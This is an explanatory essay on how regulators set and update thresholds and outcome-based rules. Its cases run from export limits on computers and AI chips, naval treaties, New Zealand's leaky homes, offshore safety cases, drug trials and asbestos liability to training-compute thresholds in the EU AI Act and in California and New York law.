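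Regulators can catch some shifted harms by measuring the outcome they care about as well as the quantity the rule limits. The EPA reads chimney monitors and also samples lakes and streams. It found that the number of lakes and streams with harmful levels of acid fell by 81% while sulphate in rain was declining. If the chimney readings had fallen but the lakes had stayed acidic, officials would have known to look for another source or a mistake in the rule.

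## What happens to a fixed threshold when the technology improves quickly?

A ton of sulphur dioxide does roughly as much damage now as it did in 1990, so Congress could set a limit in tons and leave it unchanged for decades. A limit on computing speed goes out of date much sooner. The US government learned this in the 1990s, when it required a licence to export any computer above a certain speed in order to keep powerful machines away from foreign weapons designers.

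Suppose officials set the limit at ten times the speed of an ordinary machine, and ordinary machines double in speed every 18 months. Three doublings multiply the speed by eight, so it takes about 3.3 doublings to multiply it by ten. Ordinary machines therefore reach the limit in 3.3 × 18 months, or about five years. In general:

years until overtaken = doubling time in years × log<sub>2</sub>(limit ÷ speed of an ordinary machine)

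If machines become ten times faster every five years, raising a limit from 10 to 100 times the speed of an ordinary machine makes it last ten years instead of five. Buyers can shorten that time by linking machines together. If a linked group works four times as fast as a single machine, the tenfold limit is only 2.5 times what buyers can already build, and it lasts two years.

### How the government rated a computer

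In 1991 the US Commerce Department began to rate computers by "composite theoretical performance", counted in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Category 4* of its export control list gave the method. The exporter first worked out how many additions or multiplications each processor could do in a second. It then adjusted this rate for word length, the number of binary digits (bits) in each number the processor handled:

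theoretical performance = rate × (1/3 + word length ÷ 96)

A 64-bit processor got full credit and a 32-bit processor got two-thirds. The exporter then added up the processors' scores. If the processors shared memory, the fastest counted in full and the others at 75%.

Suppose a computer has four 64-bit processors, each able to do a billion additions a second. Each processor is rated at 1,000 MTOPS, and the computer is rated at 1,000 + 3 × 750, or 3,250 MTOPS. But under the rules, exporters were not to add together the ratings of computers joined only by a local network. A customer could buy 100 of these computers and connect them over a local network, and each would still be officially rated at 3,250 MTOPS.

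### A thousandfold rise in ten years

The table shows how the limits rose. The first two rows give the official definition of a supercomputer. The other rows give the speed above which exporters needed a licence to sell to about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel.

| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
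| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

On average, the civilian limit doubled about once a year, but it rose in jumps. It stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years, and then officials raised it 27-fold in two and a half years.

The US government raised the performance limit above which computers needed an export licence mainly because ordinary machines kept reaching it. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) report in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* that most new desktop computers in 2004 performed between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). Under the 1996 limit, exporters would have needed a licence to sell many of these desktops to an office in Shanghai.

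Some of the new limits were only slightly above the speeds that officials expected computers to reach soon. In August 2000, officials chose a limit of 28,000 MTOPS because they expected a 26,000-MTOPS computer to be widely available early the next year. If speeds double every 18 months, computers close a gap of 8% in about two months. Officials next raised the limit five months after the August decision.

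Linked machines had already passed the new limit. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole system "ineffective" for this reason. One of the clusters pictured in the report was at a research centre in India. Government scientists estimated that linking the computers added only 10% to 30% to their cost.

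Clusters could only partly replace a single fast machine, because they were harder to run than to build and some problems could not be split into parts for separate machines to solve. In October 2001 a Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster did not match a stand-alone high-performance computer. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) used this finding to criticise raising the limit to 190,000, which would let countries buy machines they had struggled to build. The limit was therefore probably still slowing some weapons programmes, even though it could not stop a determined buyer from assembling a lot of computing power.

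### From what was dangerous to what was for sale

A 1998 law required the president to justify each increase in the limit to Congress by examining what foreign firms sold, what military uses the faster machines had and how those uses would affect national security. GAO found that the justifications focused on what foreign firms sold. A government-sponsored study had listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the president's report on that limit covered only 22 of them.

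Officials told GAO that they had chosen 190,000 MTOPS based on the market and on what they thought they could control. Computers at or below that speed could meet 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs. In 2001 the agency that runs the US nuclear weapons programme had concluded that machines of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to Chinese weapons designers. The limit for civilian buyers in China had already passed that level in 1999.

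The export threshold had come to reflect the speed of computers already on the market. This was partly reasonable, because a limit on something everybody sells mostly burdens exporters. But the computing power needed to design a nuclear weapon does not increase when ordinary businesses buy faster computers.

The market forecasts were also sometimes wrong. The increase to 190,000 began with a letter from a computer industry group. The president's report then predicted that ten named companies would be selling machines of about that speed by early 2002. GAO contacted the companies and found that only Unisys was making such a machine by May. Other countries that coordinated their export controls with the United States kept their limit at 28,000.

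### The repair of 2006

MTOPS also measured speed badly. Real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two, partly because the formula ignored how quickly a processor could fetch data from memory. GAO and two other groups of reviewers recommended dropping MTOPS.

In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, adopted a new measure called "adjusted peak performance". It counts only calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits, which scientific simulations need. It multiplies each processor's speed by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers at once, and by 0.3 for others. The bureau's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that vector machines were more valuable for military work. The bureau set the limit at 0.75 trillion weighted operations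 a second, which a vector machine reached at about 0.83 trillion real operations a second and a cluster of ordinary processors at 2.5 trillion.

The new measure was simpler and matched military value more closely, but the government still had to choose a level. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found no record of how officials chose 0.75. Since 2002 the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers for export to sensitive countries, with extensive conditions on their use. Under the new limit, 28 of them would have needed no licence.

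The new limit also went out of date. The governments involved agreed to raise it in 2009, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, and *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* records another increase. By then the measure had a bigger problem, because it left out calculations on short numbers, which modern AI relies on. Officials had stopped counting these in 2006 because cheap processors did so many of them that the processors' ratings came out too high. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of 2020, could do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second but fewer than 20 trillion 64-bit ones.

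### AI chips made to fit the rules

In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of chips that reached both of two limits. The first was a processing power of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a rate of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. AI developers train large models on thousands of chips working together, so slow connections waste much of the chips' power.

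The A100 scored 312 × 16, or 4,992, and exchanged 600 gigabytes a second, so it needed a licence. Nvidia then sold China the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged only 400 gigabytes a second. It also sold China a version of its next chip, the more than three times as powerful H100, with a slower connection. A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both limits, so cutting the connection speed let Nvidia sell as much processing power as it liked. These chips were legal but designed around the rule, like the Japanese cars that bunched just above a weight step.

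A year later the government dropped the limit on connection speed. It kept the 4,800 limit on processing power, now called total processing performance (TPP), and added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the density limit, a buyer could have combined several small, advanced chips that were each below 4,800. Reaching a lower band triggered a requirement that the exporter notify the government before sending the chip to China.

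Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the lower band began for a chip of its density. Its processing power was about a seventh of the H100's, but its memory was faster, which matters a great deal when a company runs a finished model for its customers. The rule did not limit memory speed. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, and the company took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and commitments to suppliers. The government reversed this decision that July.

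In January 2026 the US government went further and agreed to consider sales to China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory below a set speed. That covered Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of about 15,800. Licences for more powerful chips remained much harder to get. At the end of May the government confirmed that sales of these chips to a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company also needed a licence, as Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported.

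Chinese companies can rent chips in another country instead of buying them, and the newest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, restricts this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. To deal with the old problem of linked machines, the rule counts data centres that share work over a network as one. It also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on.

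Adding up the chips makes it harder to escape the limit by using many small ones. It also makes the rule partly use-based, since officials must find out whom a data centre serves. But the limit is still fixed. It equals about 760 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s, so as chips improve, it will cover smaller and smaller collections of them unless the government raises it.

### The 10,000-ton cruiser

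Governments had similar trouble with warships. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Most existing cruisers were well below both limits. The treaty did not limit how many cruisers a navy could build, and navies did not want to send a 7,000-ton ship to fight a 10,000-ton one. All five navies soon began building cruisers close to the maximum as their standard size.

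Total tonnage could still grow under the limit on the size of each ship, much as total pollution can grow under a limit on emissions per kilometre. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan therefore agreed in London to limit their total tonnage of cruisers with 8-inch guns as well.

Tonnage was also hard to check. The treaty counted a ship's weight when ready for sea but without fuel, and it provided no inspectors, so each navy reported its own figures. Italy's Zara-class cruisers officially weighed 10,000 tons but actually weighed more than 11,000. Britain found out when one of them, the *Gorizia*, came into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936. Several Japanese cruisers were also well over the limit. An honest navy that was careful to comply could end up at a disadvantage. The first American cruisers built to the treaty came out about 900 tons under the limit, weight that the designers could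 have used for armour.

Japan also prepared for the end of the limits. It gave its Mogami-class cruisers 6.1-inch guns so they would not count towards its quota of 8-inch ships, but designed them to take 8-inch guns later. The treaties expired at the end of 1936, and by 1940 Japan had refitted all four ships with the larger guns. This is an example of an overhang, which is progress that builds up unused under a limit and can be released quickly when the limit ends.

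### Ways to keep a threshold current

Officials can set dates for revising a threshold in advance. In 1997 a meeting of American officials, manufacturers and academics recommended re-examining any export measure for computers every two years. If machines double in speed every 18 months, they become 2.5 times as fast in two years, so each new limit must be at least 2.5 times the speed of ordinary machines to avoid covering them before the next review. Firms know when the rule will change, though not what the new limit will be, and can time their lobbying accordingly. A fixed timetable works badly when something unexpected happens between reviews, such as the appearance of an inexpensive way to link machines a month after a review.

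A threshold can instead move automatically with the technology. Scientists at Sandia, a US government laboratory, proposed checking every six months which processors had entered mass production and setting the limit at a multiple of their speed. Other experts wanted to require licences only for machines fast enough to make the published list of the world's 500 most powerful computers. Either method would remove much of the argument over each new number. But the limit would depend on sales figures or on a list that computer owners fill in themselves. A firm that takes years to design a chip also could not know for certain what the limit would be when the chip was ready.

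A moving threshold also suits some dangers better than others. If the United States mainly wants its forces to have better computers than their rivals, the limit should rise as computers improve. If it wants to stop a country designing a nuclear weapon, it should base the limit on how much computing that task takes, which doesn't rise when shops sell faster machines. A limit on AI set relative to the best current model would have the same weakness, because it could keep rising past the point where models become dangerous.

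Congress can also state the purpose of a limit in law and let an agency choose the number. An agency can act quickly. The November 2026 chip rule took effect the day the government published it, allowed 60 days for comments afterwards, and gave data centres already serving Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence. Such quick changes make it hard for firms to plan, as happened to Nvidia with its H20 chip. An agency may also rely too much on the firms it regulates, because they know the market best. Commerce Department officials told GAO that they lacked the resources for a formal study of foreign computers before the 2002 increase.

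Congress tried to prevent careless increases through the 1998 law, which made some changes wait six months, later cut to 60 days. If computers double in speed every 18 months, they become 26% faster in six months, so a new limit set only slightly above current speeds could be out of date before it took effect. The law also named MTOPS as the measure. In 2002 the commerce secretary, Donald Evans, said the government needed a change in the law to replace MTOPS, and the new measure took another four years to arrive. A legislature that lets an agency update the number should probably also let it update the measure, and require it to publish evidence about the danger as well as the market.

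The last option is an expiry date, after which a threshold lapses unless somebody renews it. This helps remove limits that no longer do any good. In January 2001 President Bill Clinton said there was no longer a meaningful standard for controlling computer exports, but he kept the controls because the law required them. But an expiry date also gives power to anyone who would prefer no limit. Japan announced in 1934 that it would not renew the naval treaty, and the other countries could not hold it to the limits after 1936. When an unnecessary limit would do less harm than having none, it is safer to keep the old limit in force until officials agree on a new one.

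## How have rules based on outcomes performed?

A limit on computing speed goes out of date as computers improve, but a rule that requires a result, such as a dry house, can stay the same because builders may use any new material that achieves it. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) accepts this advantage in theory but argues that such rules can work poorly when officials cannot define, measure or monitor the result.

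Nobody knows how often that happens. Coglianese and Nash searched the academic literature and asked regulation specialists around the world, but found no systematic study comparing performance standards with other kinds of regulation. Most of the evidence comes from the history of particular industries.

### New Zealand's leaky homes

New Zealand used to tell builders how to build. A review in 1986 found that this was expensive and left little room for cheaper methods. The Building Act 1991 replaced the specifications with a code of required results, which took effect in January 1993. Builders could follow an officially approved method or propose an "alternative solution", supported by tests, expert advice or a comparison with approved methods, as Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry*.

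In the mid-1990s a Mediterranean style of house became popular in New Zealand. It had no eaves, and its timber frame was covered with a continuous skin of fibre cement, stucco or plastered polystyrene, often with no gap behind for water to drain. Heavy rain there often comes with strong wind, which drove water through cracks and joints in the skin. The water could not get out, and the frame rotted. Preservative would have slowed the rot, but according to RICS, the surveyors' professional body, builders used untreated timber for house frames from February 1998 to March 2003. Supporters of untreated timber had argued that it would last if it stayed dry.

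*Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) points out that different people made these changes at different times and for different reasons. Each change removed one of the defences that had kept older houses sound. Even the people who warned about a particular change did not foresee their combined effect.

Inspectors did not catch the problem either. The Act let private certifiers compete with local councils to approve buildings, and it did not require inspections during construction, when the inside of the walls is still visible. May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, reports that many certifiers were poorly trained and that neither they nor the councils could judge how well the new walls would perform. Developers could build in a lenient council's area, then choose between the council and a private certifier. May calls the result a "race to the bottom".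 An official inquiry also found that the code gave too little detail about how buildings should deal with moisture from outside.

PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated in 2009 that about 42,000 homes were affected and that repairs and related costs would total NZ$11.3 billion, or roughly NZ$270,000 per home. The number of homes could have been from 22,000 to 89,000. Mosley (2025), in *Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies*, cites a cost of NZ$23 billion for the top of that range.

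### Who paid for the leaks

Builders, architects and councils were all legally liable for faulty work. But the leaks took years to appear, and by then many of the building firms had closed. New Zealand law makes liability "joint and several", so an owner can recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties. Because councils can raise local taxes, they often ended up paying the other parties' shares. In Queenstown, apartment owners claimed NZ$160 million for defects after the developer had gone into liquidation, according to Scoop's *Biggest Building Consent System Reform In Decades*. The parties settled privately.

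Private certifiers were supposed to carry insurance for such claims. When the scandal broke in 2002, insurers stopped covering leaks and certifiers went out of business. NZ Herald's *The untreated timber debate* reported that the national regulator had renewed certifiers' licences without checking that their insurance was valid.

Owners also lose the right to sue ten years after the faulty work. Mosley describes a complex of 61 townhouses in Auckland, built around 2000, whose systemic defects were found in 2024, when it was too late to sue anyone. One unit had sold for NZ$850,000, and the next sale was for about NZ$420,000. If every unit lost that much, the owners lost about NZ$26 million in total.

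May thinks the problem was that the New Zealand government gave builders freedom without holding anyone accountable for the results. May calls this accountability the "Achilles' heel" of this kind of regulation, because observing or predicting results can be expensive or impossible. It was possible in New Zealand, but the government did not want to spend the money and trusted the market to correct bad building.

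May does not think the old specifications would have prevented the leaks. Similar walls leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States, where the rules were more prescriptive. Vancouver suspended use of the walls until officials had updated the code, and American owners sued the manufacturers. But under its old rules, New Zealand would probably have noticed the problem before it became a crisis.

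The reform may even have been worth its cost. Layton converts the NZ$11.3 billion to 1991 prices, discounts it at 8% a year because the repairs came later, and subtracts the leaks that would have happened anyway. After some smaller adjustments, about NZ$1.4 billion remains. Layton calculates that a productivity gain of about 1.8% in building would have covered this cost. But this compares discounted repairs with the undiscounted value of everything built from 1993 to 2005. If construction was spread evenly over those years, discounting both would raise the required gain to about 3.3%. Neither figure includes the damage to people's health from mould and stress. A gain of 3.3% is still plausible, but nobody has shown that it happened.

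New Zealand kept its outcome-based code but made it more cautious in 2004, and it now requires councils to prove their competence before they can approve buildings. A bill that had its first reading in July 2026 would replace joint and several liability with proportionate liability, so each party would pay only for its share of the fault. Suppose repairs cost $300,000, a court finds the builder 80% at fault and the council 20%, and the builder is bankrupt. Under the current rule, the council pays the full $300,000. Under proportionate liability, it would pay $60,000, and the owner would be left with the other $240,000. The bill therefore also requires warranties for new homes, according to MBIE's *Building Amendment Bill introduced to support faster, fairer building system*.

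Until 1987, a public body in New Zealand guaranteed building work. The commission that designed the 1991 reform recommended creating a similar body to deal with the risks of the new code, but the government went ahead with the reform without one.

### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

Officials can judge a house by whether it leaks, but they need to judge an oil platform's safety before an accident happens. On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, a platform in the British North Sea, started a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped through a loosely fitted cover and exploded. The platform's fire walls were not designed to withstand an explosion, and the fire burst pipelines carrying gas from neighbouring platforms. The disaster killed 167 people, many of whom died from smoke while waiting for rescue in the accommodation block.

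Workers on Piper Alpha should have learned about the missing valve from the platform's written permits, but staff did not follow the permit system properly. A government inspector who visited a month earlier did not notice this. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that the existing rules focused too much on prescribing equipment. An inspector could confirm that every required item was in place without learning whether the crew could prevent a disaster.

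Cullen recommended that each operator write a "safety case", a documented argument that it has its major risks under control. Regulations made this compulsory from 1992. The operator must identify what could cause a major accident, estimate how likely and how severe each would be, and explain how it will prevent them and get people out alive. The platform may not operate until the regulator accepts the case. The rule is management-based, but it also sets a goal, because the operator must reduce the risks to "as low as reasonably practicable", much like the ALARA principle in radiation protection.

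Regulators soon had to put numbers on the goal. Every platform must have a refuge where the crew can survive until they escape. Official guidance set a maximum chance of one in 1,000 per year that an accident would make the refuge unusable too soon. Engineers have to calculate that chance, as they do the chance of a meltdown.

No fire or explosion on a British platform has killed nearly as many people since Piper Alpha exploded in 1988, but this is limited evidence that safety has improved. Britain had produced North Sea gas for 21 years before that disaster. If disasters on that scale happened once every 21 years on average, and safety did not improve, there would be a 16% chance of having none in the next 38 years.

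Oil and gas leaks are more common than disasters, so they provide a faster check on safety. The more serious leaks on British platforms have become much rarer since the 1990s, although the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, reported a rise from 61 to 85 in the year to March 2010. North Sea production fell by more than half after 1999, and equipment improved, so the decline in leaks is not all due to safety cases. The record is consistent with Cullen's reform having made platforms safer, but it does not show by how much.

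Critics worry that a safety case can become mere paperwork. Between 2004 and 2007 the regulator inspected nearly 100 offshore installations and found that many operators were neglecting to maintain safety equipment, even though it had accepted safety cases from all of them. A participant at the workshop that Coglianese and Nash describe warned of "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm sincerely interprets its own models in a way that makes its plans look safe.

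The worst British example is the 2006 loss of a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance plane that caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors had recently finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the contractors had listed many hazards without resolving them, and that everyone involved had assumed the plane was safe because it had flown for decades. A careful safety case would have found the danger from the fuel and hot-air pipes that probably caused the fire. Safety cases give little protection when the people who write and check them already believe the conclusion.

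### Medicines and the controlled trial

Drug companies must also argue that their products are safe before selling them, but they have better evidence than oil companies do. Since 1962, American law has required a company to show in well-controlled studies that a new drug works. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then decides whether the benefits outweigh the harms for a stated use, such as treating high blood pressure in adults. The rule does not specify what the drug must contain or how it must work in the body.

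In a typical trial, researchers randomly assign patients to take either the new medicine or a dummy pill. Suppose 5,000 heart patients take each, and 500 die on the dummy pill and 400 on the medicine. That difference of 100 deaths is much larger than the difference of about 29 that chance alone would typically produce. The researchers can judge whether the medicine works without knowing which patients it saved. A court deciding whether radiation caused one person's cancer has no such comparison.

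This works because the trial tests the same tablet that pharmacies will sell, and another team can repeat the test. Patients also respond to many medicines within months or a few years. The company has to prove its case before it earns anything from sales, so it can't avoid responsibility by going bankrupt first, as New Zealand's builders did.

The test is expensive. Wouters, McKee and Luyten estimated in 2020 that the median cost of bringing a new medicine to market was about $1 billion, including the cost of failed medicines and of tying up money for years. Some patients also die while a medicine that would have helped them is still in trials.

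Trials can also miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial giving the medicine to 3,000 people has a 74% chance of including no cases. Longer trials may also reveal harms that earlier ones missed. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, when a long trial found that the drug roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Regulators therefore continue to collect reports of harm after a medicine goes on sale.

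Companies often save time by measuring a "surrogate endpoint", a proxy that changes sooner than the patient's health does. A trial of a blood pressure medicine can measure blood pressure in weeks but might need years to count strokes.

A surrogate can be badly wrong. People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that effectively suppressed the irregular beats. Researchers then counted deaths in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Among patients assigned to either of two of the drugs, 63 of 755 died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. The irregular beats had been a sign of danger, but suppressing them did not remove it, and the drugs had dangers of their own. This is the "causal" variant of Goodhart's law, and it occurred without anyone trying to game the measure.

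Other surrogates have worked well. The amount of HIV in a patient's blood predicted well whether treatment would prevent AIDS, and using it brought effective drugs to patients years earlier. The difference is that researchers checked this one against illness and death across many trials.

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve medicines for serious diseases based on a surrogate measure that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, if the company promises a further trial. In 2008 it approved the drug Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth. Later trials did not show that patients lived longer, and the FDA withdrew that approval in 2011. Companies have little reason to hurry a trial that might force them to stop selling a drug, so in 2022 Congress let the FDA require that the further trial be under way before approval.

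### Asbestos and the delay before liability

American law relied heavily on making asbestos firms pay after the harm was done. Asbestos is a fibrous, fire-resistant mineral that builders and shipyards used widely as insulation. Inhaling the fibres can cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs that usually appears 20 to 50 years later. Workers could not easily win damages from manufacturers until 1973, when a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for Clarence Borel, an insulation worker whom the manufacturers had not adequately warned of the danger.

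By then millions of people had breathed the fibres. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, estimated in 2005 that about 730,000 people had brought claims by the end of 2002, costing firms and their insurers $70 billion. Claimants received about 42 cents of each dollar, and most of the rest went on legal costs. At least 73 firms had gone bankrupt, including the largest manufacturer, Johns-Manville, which filed for bankruptcy in 1982. The trust that took over its debts to victims ran short of money and from 1995 paid only 10% of the value of each claim.

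The threat of liability was a weak incentive partly because it was distant. At a discount rate of 8%, damages of $1 million due in 30 years cost a firm only about $99,000 today, and a manager might reasonably expect to have retired by then. Two of Shavell's reasons for regulating in advance applied to asbestos, since victims could not sue in time and many firms could not pay.

Regulators eventually began measuring asbestos fibres in the air instead of cases of disease. Since 1994, US employers have had to keep workers' average exposure over an eight-hour day at or below 0.1 fibres per cubic centimetre. An inspector can take an air sample and have the result in days. The limit is a threshold on one measurable quantity, and like a radiation dose limit, it depends on an estimate of how exposure leads to cancer.

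### Choosing where to measure

Coglianese's work suggests that an outcome-based rule is likely to save money and encourage invention when officials can define the result and check whether firms have achieved it. The New Zealand and asbestos cases suggest that officials must also be able to do this soon enough to prevent more harm, and while somebody responsible can still pay. Drug trials mostly meet these conditions. New Zealand's leaky homes were discovered too late to prevent more harm or to make those responsible pay.

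If the final result appears too late, regulators need something they can measure earlier. If builders put up 5,000 houses a year with a new kind of wall, and rot takes eight years to show, they will have built 40,000 houses before the first warning. If officials measured the damp inside the walls after two years, they would have a warning after 10,000. But damp is only a proxy for rot. A wall may be wet for a few weeks and then dry out without rotting, or a meter in the wrong place may miss the damp.

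Officials can also limit how many people a new method could harm while they learn its risks. Zuccollo and Hensen discuss a trial in which the regulator would allow only 1,000 houses of a new design until it understood the risks. They doubt this would work for housing, because defects take so long to appear that useful inventions would be delayed for years. They think public insurance would have suited New Zealand better. But insurance pays for repairs, so it would be less useful against a harm that kills people.

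Coglianese and Nash report that it may be better to require a specific method where a mistake would be disastrous and the method is known to work well. Regulators can still allow alternatives that a firm shows are at least as safe. Many small firms like having an approved method because working out their own is expensive.

American meat inspection combines a firm's own plan with a measured result. Government inspectors test meat for *Salmonella* against an enforceable limit. Plants must test for *E. coli* themselves, but when May was writing there was too little evidence to set an enforceable limit. ConAgra, a large meat company, had repeated problems at one beef plant from January 2001, and inspectors failed to act. In the summer of 2002 the company recalled 19 million pounds of meat linked to an *E. coli* outbreak.

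## Can the computing power used in training anchor rules for AI?

Training compute is one of the earliest quantities a regulator can measure for an AI model, and laws in Europe and the United States already use it to identify models that need extra scrutiny.

### Counting the operations

Developers call a model's internal numbers parameters, and the fragments of text it trains on tokens. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. It performs about four more to work out how each parameter should change. This gives a simple estimate:

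training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on the same amount of text takes 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, well above the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is about this size, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts its training compute at 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

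An official can check the estimate against the hardware. Suppose the developer ran 16,000 chips for 65 days, or 5.6 million seconds. Each chip can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second but averages 40% of that speed because it spends much of its time waiting for data. Together, the chips perform 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which matches the result from the formula. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe both methods.

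At $2 per chip per hour, that run costs about $50 million. That total is realistic. Epoch AI estimates that training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

### The thresholds now in law

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
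| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework | January 2027 |

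All three laws use compute as a trigger.

The EU's threshold creates only a presumption. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing it, or of learning that it will. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider may then argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the extra duties end if the Commission agrees. The Commission can also impose those duties on a model below the threshold if it considers the model as capable as the most advanced ones. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

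The American laws target disasters. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. New York's law uses the same figures, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that fines there can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has passed a similar law, which takes effect in 2027.

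The federal government used this threshold first but has since abandoned it. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Biden administration also issued export rules for models above the same threshold in its last days, and the Trump administration withdrew them in May 2025. Congress has not enacted a compute threshold.

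### How many models the thresholds catch

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and another 22 that might be. Only a few were above 10<sup>26</sup>. Nobody has published a reliable count for late 2026, but two forecasts give an idea of it.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) predicted about 30 notable models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the start of 2027, when New York's law takes effect, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) predicted 103 to 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above the American one. Some of these models will never go on sale in Europe or New York, so the laws will cover fewer models than these forecasts count.

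A threshold could instead move with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning forecast that a law covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much computing power as the largest would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. That steadiness would help an agency plan its staffing, but the threshold would share the weakness of the old limits on computer exports, which followed the market rather than the danger.

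### Why regulators like compute

Sastry, Heim, Belfield and others (2024) made an early case for governing AI through computing power. They pointed out that large collections of chips are hard to hide, that officials can count chips and operations, and that only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Data and algorithms have none of these advantages, because anyone can copy them at almost no cost.

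Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler added in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is known before a model exists. Developers have to reserve thousands of chips in advance, so a law can require safety work before the model can do any damage. Small developers also stay outside the law's reach because they can't afford that much compute. At the $2 price, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP costs about $140 million, more than a university department would spend.

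Officials who can see a developer's records can therefore measure compute well, but outsiders have a harder time. When developers publish too little, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its test scores, and its estimates are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the estimate is 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the true figure could easily be 7 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is below the EU's threshold. A regulator that relies on developers' own reports should compare them with records from chip suppliers and data centres.

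A bigger problem is that developers can game the threshold. A developer that expects to use 1.02 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP can stop training slightly early and avoid the American laws entirely, with almost no loss in the model's ability. Japanese carmakers similarly added weight to their cars to reach an easier fuel target. Developers have only a modest incentive to do this while the laws mainly require them to publish documents, which costs little compared with a $140 million training run. The incentive would be much stronger under a cap.

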